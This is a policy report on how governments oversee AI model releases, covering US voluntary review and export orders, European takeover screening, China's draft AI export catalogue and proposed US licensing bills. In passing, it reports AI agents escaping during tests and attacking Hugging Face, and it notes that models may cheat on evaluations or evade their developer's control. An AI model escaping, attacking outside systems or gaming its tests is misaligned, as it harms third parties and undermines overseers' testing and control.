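Days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

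The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the companies. The White House published the resulting dates on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
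| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, and none requires a company to wait for an auditor or an official before a release. They may still be useful if they regularly give boards safety information they did not have before.

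### Is the review voluntary?

The American review is not compulsory under the text of Executive Order 14409, although some trade websites now describe it that way. The September accord also contains no duty to submit a model, and the state laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois do not require approval before a release. Google reportedly gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon voluntarily when it released the model in stages that autumn.

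Critics from different political camps argue that the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June executive order established involuntary preapproval in practice, and cites the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the finished framework voluntary "in name only".

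Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for their view, because he openly linked a voluntary review to the power to restrict a launch. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

If Tern ignored the framework and opened its new model to the public, it would break no law. But the same day, it could receive a letter like Anthropic's, lose most of its foreign customers and perhaps have to shut down completely. Even if Tern's lawyers expected to win in court, its managers might prefer to give officials 30 days with the model.

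The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for this theory than it first seems, because Anthropic had not refused anything and received the order even after working with the government on testing before the launch. Under a real approval system, a company that passed the review could normally rely on the result. The American review gives developers no such assurance, although it puts them under much of the same pressure as a licensing system would.

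The threat also has limits. The framework leaves out open models, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably never take part. An export order restricts foreign access, so a developer that could reliably identify Americans could keep serving them. Each new order would also be another chance to challenge the department's unusual reading of export law.

The American system is therefore best described as voluntary pre-release testing, backed by the government's power to stop a model. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that an informal objection from the White House may be enough to delay a launch by one of the few companies with the strongest closed models. If officials say nothing, an American developer can launch, whereas a Chinese company with a new public chatbot has to wait for its filing number.

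## Government approval of takeovers and technology exports

The UK, France and Germany can require a buyer to get government approval before taking a large stake in an AI developer, although they can't require the developer to get approval before releasing a model. Whether this requirement covers a particular AI company depends on definitions that all three countries wrote before ChatGPT existed.

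### What each country screens

British law defines AI broadly but requires approval for takeovers of only some AI companies. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that list the sensitive sectors, defines AI as technology for programming or training software or devices to perceive their surroundings through data, interpret data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. This definition covers almost any modern model, but a buyer must notify the government only if the company works on AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

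Under France's monetary and financial code, foreign investors need the economy minister's authorisation to invest in sensitive activities. AI is on a list of critical technologies, and research on it counts as sensitive if the company intends the results for a sensitive activity such as defence. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance instead describes the AI it covers by the harm someone could do with it.

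The EU leaves the approval of takeovers to its member states, but a revised regulation that entered into force on 16 July 2026 obliges each of them to have a system for screening foreign investment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*. Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council backs major reform of investment screening* (2026) explains that buyers will need prior authorisation to acquire companies that research, develop or produce the AI technologies listed in the regulation's first annex. Member states have until 17 January 2028 to adapt their laws, as Paul Weiss' *The new EU FDI Screening Regulation* notes.

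| | UK | France | Germany | Revised EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security | AI research intended for sensitive activities such as defence | Self-optimising AI that could carry out cyberattacks, imitate people to spread disinformation, or analyse voices, faces or movements for repressive surveillance | AI technologies in Annex I |
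| Buyers covered | All, including British ones | Non-EU buyers, and EU buyers who take control | Buyers from outside the EU and its EFTA neighbours, such as Switzerland | Non-EU investors, including through EU subsidiaries they control |
| Stake that triggers a filing | More than 25% of shares or votes | More than 25% of votes, or 10% in a listed company, for non-EU buyers | 20% of votes | No single percentage |
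| Review period | 30 working days, then up to 75 more | 30 working days, then up to 45 more | Two months, then four more, with possible extensions | Common minimum rules on timing |
| Penalties for going ahead without approval | Deal void; fine up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher; up to five years in prison | Deal void; fine up to twice the investment, 10% of the target's turnover or €5 million, whichever is highest | Deal has no effect; fine up to €500,000 for negligence; up to five years in prison for intent | Left to member states |
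| Power to forbid or attach conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | National governments decide |

Governments can review a deal even if it does not require a filing. British ministers can call in a purchase that gives the buyer only "material influence" up to five years after completion, though they must act within six months of learning about it. Germany's economy ministry can examine any purchase of 25% or more of a company's votes by a buyer from outside the EU and EFTA. The EU regulation will require all member states to have a similar power. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*, member states will probably be able to reopen completed deals for at least 15 months, and some for five years.

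### An American offer for 30%

Suppose an American company offers to buy 30% of the shares and votes in Mistral, enough to cross the French threshold. Because Mistral supplies the armed forces and does joint research with the defence AI agency, the buyer could hardly argue that Mistral's technology has no sensitive use. The buyer would have to apply to the economy ministry and might wait 75 working days, or about three and a half months. If the minister does not answer in time, French law treats the silence as a refusal.

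Mistral's foreign shareholders probably did not need this permission. ASML is Dutch, so it would need permission only to take control. The September 2026 funding round was too small to put any new investor above 25%.

The same offer for DeepL would exceed Germany's 20% threshold, but the AI category may not apply, since translating a contract is neither a cyberattack nor surveillance. However, the ordinance's test is what a product could do, and the ministry could point out that software for translating live speech would help someone analyse intercepted calls. Even if DeepL fell outside the category, the ministry could still review the deal because 30% is above the 25% threshold that would then apply. A careful buyer would therefore ask the ministry for a certificate of non-objection before completing the purchase.

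Clearance would usually be quick. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the ministry cleared about 41% of notified deals within 30 days in 2025 and nearly three-quarters within 40. American investors accounted for about 47% of the 339 deals that companies notified that year.

Now suppose the target is Tern, as an independent British laboratory. The offer crosses the 25% line, so the buyer must get approval if Tern develops AI for cyber security, robotics or tracking. Buying a lab that sells a model for finding software flaws would clearly require approval. Buying one that offers only a general chatbot might not, even if its model found those flaws just as well, because the British test depends on the purpose of the work. A full review could take 105 working days (21 weeks).

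Ministers plan to change this definition. In its March 2026 consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised to focus the main AI category on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude most that only use them. A frontier developer would then find it hard to argue that the rules didn't cover it. The change still needed legislation in late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

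### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time, British ministers could intervene in a takeover on security grounds only under the Enterprise Act 2002, which was mainly a competition law. With few exceptions, the Act applied only if the target had a British turnover above £70 million, or if the merger created or increased a share of at least 25% of the supply of some product or service. DeepMind had almost no revenue and nothing on sale, so the deal met neither test. The 2021 Act does not cover the purchase because it applies only to deals completed since 12 November 2020.

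If Google were buying the DeepMind of 2014 today, the government would probably review the deal, though Google might not have to request a review. DeepMind was then best known for software that learned to play Atari games, which is not clearly work on tracking, robotics or cyber security. But ministers could still call the deal in, and they would be unlikely to overlook a foreign takeover of the country's leading AI lab. Google DeepMind now builds models for robots and tools for finding security flaws, so anyone buying it from Google would need approval first.

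Owners can still reorganise a company's management without a security review if nobody acquires new rights over it, as Google did with the lab in August 2026.

### Reviews of AI deals

Governments approve most of the deals they examine. British officials cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). RUSI counts nine final orders that year, only one of which prohibited a deal. Buyers with Chinese links were involved in 30% of the deals that ministers called in for closer scrutiny, and buyers with American links in 23%.

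Ministers first used the British Act to prohibit a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The university would have kept ownership of the technology, which processes images inside the camera chip, but the government feared that it could help build military capabilities.

China has blocked a much larger AI deal, in which, on paper, an American company, Meta, was buying a Singaporean one, Manus. Manus makes an AI agent that became well known in spring 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026). Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according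 to WTOP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Chinese officials cared more about where the technology came from. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said that companies had to follow Chinese law on outward investment, technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*), so it gave other companies little idea of what would have been acceptable. *The Meta-Manus deal*, a legal analysis (Zhou, 2026), calls this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

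The German government reportedly supported a takeover of the Heidelberg developer Aleph Alpha by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and governments. heise online's *A political marriage?* cited a report that the government also planned to become an important customer of the merged company. Under the terms described in The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine in Aleph Alpha, and the company would have headquarters in both countries. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, would lead a $600 million funding round.

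Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha still needed regulators' approval when the companies announced it. An investment review would be normal, because Cohere is from outside the EU and Aleph Alpha works for public authorities. No result is publicly known, but Germany's economy ministry does not usually announce clearances. The digital ministry had reportedly argued for the deal, so the economy ministry would be judging the security risks of a takeover that another ministry had encouraged.

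A ministry can also stop a deal without issuing a decision. In 2025 the Italian gas network operator Snam gave up its plan to buy 24.99% of a German competitor after the German economy ministry raised concerns about a Chinese state company's indirect minority stake in Snam, according to Dechert. A similar warning could make an investor in an AI company withdraw.

### Can control over ownership become control over releases?

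Approving a buyer does not by itself give a government any say over what the company releases later. If France let an American company buy 30% of Mistral, the new shareholder could then press for an early launch. The economy minister could object only if the approval included a condition about launches.

Governments use conditions much more often than prohibitions. Eight of the nine British orders in 2025–26 let the deal go ahead on conditions. RUSI reports that in 2025 the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to maintain manufacture and supply from the UK. French law lets the minister require a buyer to keep know-how in France and to change how the company is governed. A minister could try to impose a similar condition on an AI lab, such as giving AISI every new model a month before release.

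Such a condition might be lawful in the UK, where conditions must be necessary and proportionate to a security risk that the purchase creates. Foreign ownership could plausibly end AISI's access to models, as the White House's request to American developers in September 2026 showed. Requiring a minister's consent for every release would be harder to defend, because a dangerous model would be a risk whoever owned the lab. No published order is known to regulate the release of an AI model.

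Breaking a condition set by the government would at least carry penalties. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to agree in 2014 that nobody would use their technology for military purposes, but the agreement was private and the British government could not enforce it. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The larger weakness of screening is that a government can bargain only when someone wants to buy. If Mistral's founders keep control and never sell a large stake to a foreign company, France will never be able to use screening to impose conditions on Mistral. Companies can also get much of what they want without buying shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid for a licence to its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger and cleared it, but a security filing requirement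 based on shareholdings alone would not have covered it. The Manchester case suggests that British ministers could act against the licence in such a deal, though perhaps not against the hiring.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

China controls technology exports through a catalogue with two lists. According to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, companies need a government licence to export technologies on the restricted list and may not export those on the prohibited list. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract. The commerce ministry first restricted AI technologies in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against TikTok. The additions included technology for personalised recommendations, which TikTok depends on, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland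 China*.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a much longer list. The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for 26. The AI entries include:

| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and varies it | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive class of data | Prohibited |
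| High-performance agents mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Core technology of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Licence |
| Agent technology above certain limits, such as reliably planning 20 steps or coordinating 60 agents | Licence |

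A model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the fifth row. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the ranking condition could cover a model trained with less compute, depending on which ranking officials use.

Whether something counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that companies do not need a licence to let people abroad use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Small versions that run on the user's own device are also outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud there.

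A student in Paris could therefore keep using Alibaba's Qwen online, but a Chinese developer would need a licence to supply a powerful closed model for a French bank to run on its own servers. The American order of June 2026 had nearly the opposite effect, because it cut off foreigners who only used Anthropic's models over the internet.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣智慧 applies this exemption to some leading models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE cannot use the exemption because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public.

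Future open-source releases get less freedom because they would need licences, though they would qualify for automatic ones, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. This would extend official control to publishing the weights of powerful models, which China's filing system for public services does not seem to cover. As long as the licence is automatic, the rule is close to a notification requirement. But developers would have to apply, so the ministry could later make approval harder to get without creating a new system.

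The announcement already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies. According to 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, this requirement applies from 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. They must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Registration is also required when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China, so a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus could require it. The public could comment until 15 November, and the catalogue was still a draft in early December.

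### British and EU export rules

Neither the British nor the EU export list has an entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. Both sets of rules treat sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, so they could cover weights if the lists included them. In January 2025 the US announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

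Recent European changes to export controls have mainly concerned hardware. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reproduces the British government's summary of changes due on 1 December 2026. The summary includes controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment but does not mention model weights. In 2025, the EU added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to its list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

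A model may still need a licence because of its purpose or destination. Both lists cover software specially designed for military use and some tools for breaking into computers. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. Published weights, such as those of Mistral Large 4, are largely outside the lists because both exempt software in the public domain.

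Governments could go further without new treaties. EU law lets a member state require licences for unlisted dual-use items on public security grounds, so France could control exports of powerful closed models on its own. British ministers could add model weights to the UK list through regulations. Such a rule would let a government stop a developer from sending its weights abroad, but not from launching the model at home. Applying it to foreigners who use the model through a website would raise the same dispute over remote access as in the US.

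## Attempts to make approval of AI releases compulsory

On 1 March 2024 the Indian government told technology companies to get its permission before offering certain AI models to the public. It withdrew the demand two weeks later. Legislators in London and Washington have since drafted much stricter rules, but by early December 2026 none had become law.

### India's advisory of March 2024

About a week before the advisory, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and posted the answer online. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, accused Google of breaking Indian law. A general election was due to begin in April.

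The IT ministry sent the advisory to online platforms and other intermediaries, meaning companies that carry or host other people's content. These companies needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label the models' output as possibly wrong and tell the ministry within 15 days how they had complied. Since all language models make mistakes, "unreliable" could describe any of them. The ministry did not explain how to apply, what officials would look for or how long they could take to decide.

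The demand also had little basis in law. The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it in 2021, which protect platforms that take proper care from liability for users' content. Neither requires permission to release software. A platform that ignored the advisory might have had to defend its immunity in court, but would have faced no set penalty for launching without consent. Chandrasekhar told reporters that the advisory was not binding but signalled where regulation was going.

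Start-up founders and investors attacked the plan immediately. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms would need permission, but the advisory did not include that limit. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirements to get permission and to submit a report within 15 days. The ministry had no law, office or test to support the approval system it had asked for, and the loudest complaints came from an industry it wanted to help. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

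### Newer laws in South Korea, Vietnam and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not require approval of general models. Developers that use at least 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, must assess and reduce its risks and report the results to the science ministry. A company can ask the ministry whether its product counts as "high-impact", a class that includes some tools for health care and lending. The answer determines which duties apply, but the company can launch without it. The ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

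Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, comes closer to prior approval for some uses. Providers classify their own systems by risk and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a medium-risk or high-risk system into use. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, and an outside body must certify the types on a government list. A general chatbot would probably be medium-risk, so its provider would only have to notify the ministry.

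Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is milder than either, since it relies on companies' cooperation and sets no penalties.

### The British superintelligence bill

British ministers still rely on voluntary testing, but campaigners want Parliament to make approval of AI releases compulsory. ControlAI, a group that opposes the development of superintelligence, has drafted a law to do this, and a bill with the same title went before Parliament in September 2026.

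ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or overpower the British government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate such a system. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model's weights, except where it needed them as evidence.

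The draft has no procedure for giving permission. Under an approval law, a developer could submit a model and perhaps get a yes. Here it would have to work out for itself whether its research was legal, and the answer could be no long before anything resembling superintelligence existed. Two examples show how early the ban might apply:

- A developer would commit an offence if it deliberately made a model materially better at breaking into computers on its own. The draft treats this skill as a step towards superintelligence, along with manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
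- Work on automating AI research would also be an offence if the AI itself largely determined the direction or methods of that research without a person's approval at each stage.

A lab could also break the law through recklessness. If its work had materially improved one of the dangerous skills, the courts would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The lab could then be guilty if it went ahead where a reasonable developer would have stopped. General training often improves a model's hacking along with its other skills, so routine work at Google DeepMind could raise the question of recklessness.

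The Home Secretary could stop work in two ways. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work would contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction would require only that a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if there had been no offence. Each direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. This emergency power is broader than the European Commission's power to impose interim measures, which requires evidence of an infringement.

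Both powers would matter most to companies that do a substantial part of their work in the UK. Activities carried out wholly abroad would not be an offence, so Google might avoid much of the law by moving research from London to California. To address this, the draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year to discuss one. Even so, the UK could lose its best-known AI lab well before other countries agreed to anything. Bills that ministers don't sponsor also rarely become law.

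### How Congress returned to licensing

OpenAI once supported government licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create a licensing agency. The think tank says opinion in Washington then turned against regulation, although a few senators kept pursuing it. A 2024 bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department.

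In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that deployed a model without complying would have been fined at least $1 million a day, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, officials would also have been required to recommend licensing requirements based on the test results, which left the decision about full licensing until later.

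The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived interest in compulsory approval. On 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and for independent examination of models both before companies use them internally and before public release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

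By then senators were already negotiating a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed three rival proposals, none of which had a date for a vote: Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Hawley and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

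Opponents also blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government 45 days' access to a model before release, compared with 30 days under President Trump's voluntary scheme. The access requirement alone would not have given officials the power to approve or block a release.

### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three more ambitious bills on 4 December. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

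| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay |
| Is approval needed before release? | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | No | No |
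| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, if it convinces a court |
| Grounds | The model lacks approval or is dangerous | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The model is dangerous; there are no binding federal safety standards | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
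| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft in the House | House bill, revised in November | Leaked draft |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full prior-approval requirement. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, sponsors the bill. His press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

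The SAFE AI Act has a similar proposal, in which government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, although it would not require a general licence. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

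It is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, since Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. Maloy argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

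The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine government testing might not begin until September 2028.

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. In the July version, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these orders could also apply to models a developer used only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives a 180-day deadline for each of three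 sets of rules, including those for licensing the outside verifiers who test models. The Act would therefore license the verifiers, not the models.

Anthropic's draft would limit government power most. It would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found such a danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The Next Web reported in October that officials would have to prove the risk in court. A company spokesperson called the draft "sensible policies".

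Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. For example, Commerce needed only a letter to issue its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5. In court, it would have struggled to prove an imminent billion-dollar risk, given Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could do most of the same things. Anthropic has a fair complaint about how officials treated it, but a court test strict enough to prevent another such order might also delay a justified one.

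Suppose Tern finishes all its tests and still has no answer from the government on the morning of its launch. Under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait. Under the SAFE AI Act it could probably launch if its model met the standards and the Commerce Secretary had not objected. Under the other two proposals it could launch unless officials had used their power to block the model.

As of early December 2026, all of these bills have about a month left to pass. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but Trump could veto a licensing law and has so far preferred voluntary agreements with the companies.

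### Reasons to require approval

Some harms can't be undone by a later order. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model the next day won't stop the outbreak, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them at all. Whether this justifies delaying every powerful model depends on how likely the harm is and how large. Suppose a review costs $200 million in delayed benefits and has a 50% chance of spotting an irreversible danger if there is one. The delay is worthwhile if:

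probability of danger × 50% × size of harm > $200 million

The probability of the danger would need to exceed 40% for a harm of $1 billion, the figure in Anthropic's draft, but only 0.4% for a harm of $100 billion. People who expect ordinary accidents and people who fear a pandemic can therefore disagree about approval even if both reason correctly.

A check before release may come too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a company's own test, so a rule about public releases would not have prevented the attack. This is a good reason to examine models before internal use as well, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, though doing so would involve the government much more in companies' daily research.

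Supporters also compare AI with medicines. A drug company has to show its product is safe and effective before selling it. The comparison works well for the burden of proof but less well for the tests. A trial measures a drug's effect on a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and may cheat on its evaluation. Opponents conclude that regulators could not make sensible decisions with such poor tests. Supporters can answer that poor tests are also a reason to be cautious about releasing models, and that a regulator could start with a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

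The argument that licensing would make the rules clearer applies only to the US, where officials already influence launches informally. When the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 launch in June 2026, Altman announced the change as "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. A licensing law could replace such private requests with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current approach.

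However, unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's use of export controls, a developer could still receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic after winning approval under MONITOR.

### Objections to approval

Delays in approval matter because models change quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after opening Gemini 4 Argon to everyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and either model might be out of date after a wait that long. Delay can also reduce safety, since defenders may be able to use a new model to find and fix software flaws. Evaluators could avoid much of the wait by working alongside the developer during training. Regulators could also approve a company's testing methods once and review only models that are clearly more capable, though someone would have to decide which models those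 are.

A shortage of testers would lengthen any delay. Even the EU's AI Office began enforcement with a small evaluation unit. Private evaluators could add capacity, but developers may choose and pay them, as Anthropic's draft allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. Congress could fund this testing through fees on those companies, as it funds much of the FDA's drug review.

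A director of the trade group NetChoice warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that FRONTIER's audits could put trade secrets at risk. Strict confidentiality rules would reduce that risk, and the most capable labs already voluntarily share unreleased models with government testers.

A more serious danger is that politicians could use approval to punish or reward companies. India demanded approval after a chatbot gave an embarrassing answer about its prime minister, and China's filing system includes tests of what chatbots say about politics. An American administration that disliked a company's views could leave its application unanswered. An independent regulator, narrow safety criteria and quick appeals would make abuse harder, but even a developer with a strong case might avoid suing an agency whose consent it needed for its next model.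 This is probably the best argument for letting officials stop releases instead of approving them, because they would then have to act openly and justify what they do.

Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI or Google can pay a team of lawyers and wait two months for an answer, while a start-up might run out of money. A high threshold would exempt most newcomers. The July version of FRONTIER, for example, reserved its continuing outside assessments for "very large frontier developers", measured by revenue and spending. The threshold would need regular review, because cheaper training can let smaller companies build models with dangerous abilities.

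Finally, requiring approval in one country can't keep out open models from another. If the US delayed a closed model, people could download a similar one from China once it existed. Closed models recently led open ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. A 30-day review would use up at most a quarter of that lead, but a ten-month review would outlast it. The delay might still be useful if banks and hospitals used it to repair their systems. A government could also apply the rule to companies that host foreign models within its borders, though not to everyone who runs a private copy.

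### When silence counts as approval

Developers want a deadline for the government's answer. But if the law lets them launch once the deadline passes, an overworked regulator will in effect approve models it hasn't finished reviewing.

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, under OpenAI's proposals of June 2026, the government evaluator, CAISI, could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if testing was unfinished at the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish testing in time.

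Suppose a regulator has three teams and each needs 30 days to examine a model. The regulator can then examine about 36 models a year. If developers submit 50, about 14 will reach the deadline without a full review and go on sale anyway. A developer with a doubtful model could improve its chances of release by submitting it when the teams are busiest. Without the automatic deadline, those 14 models would have to wait, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more testers.

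If officials do not answer an application by the deadline, a real-world AI test can go ahead in Germany, but a foreign takeover is blocked in France. The French rule protects the state but lets it reject a deal without explaining why. A law on AI releases could let the regulator pause the deadline when a developer's evidence is incomplete, and require the regulator to give written reasons for any further delay.

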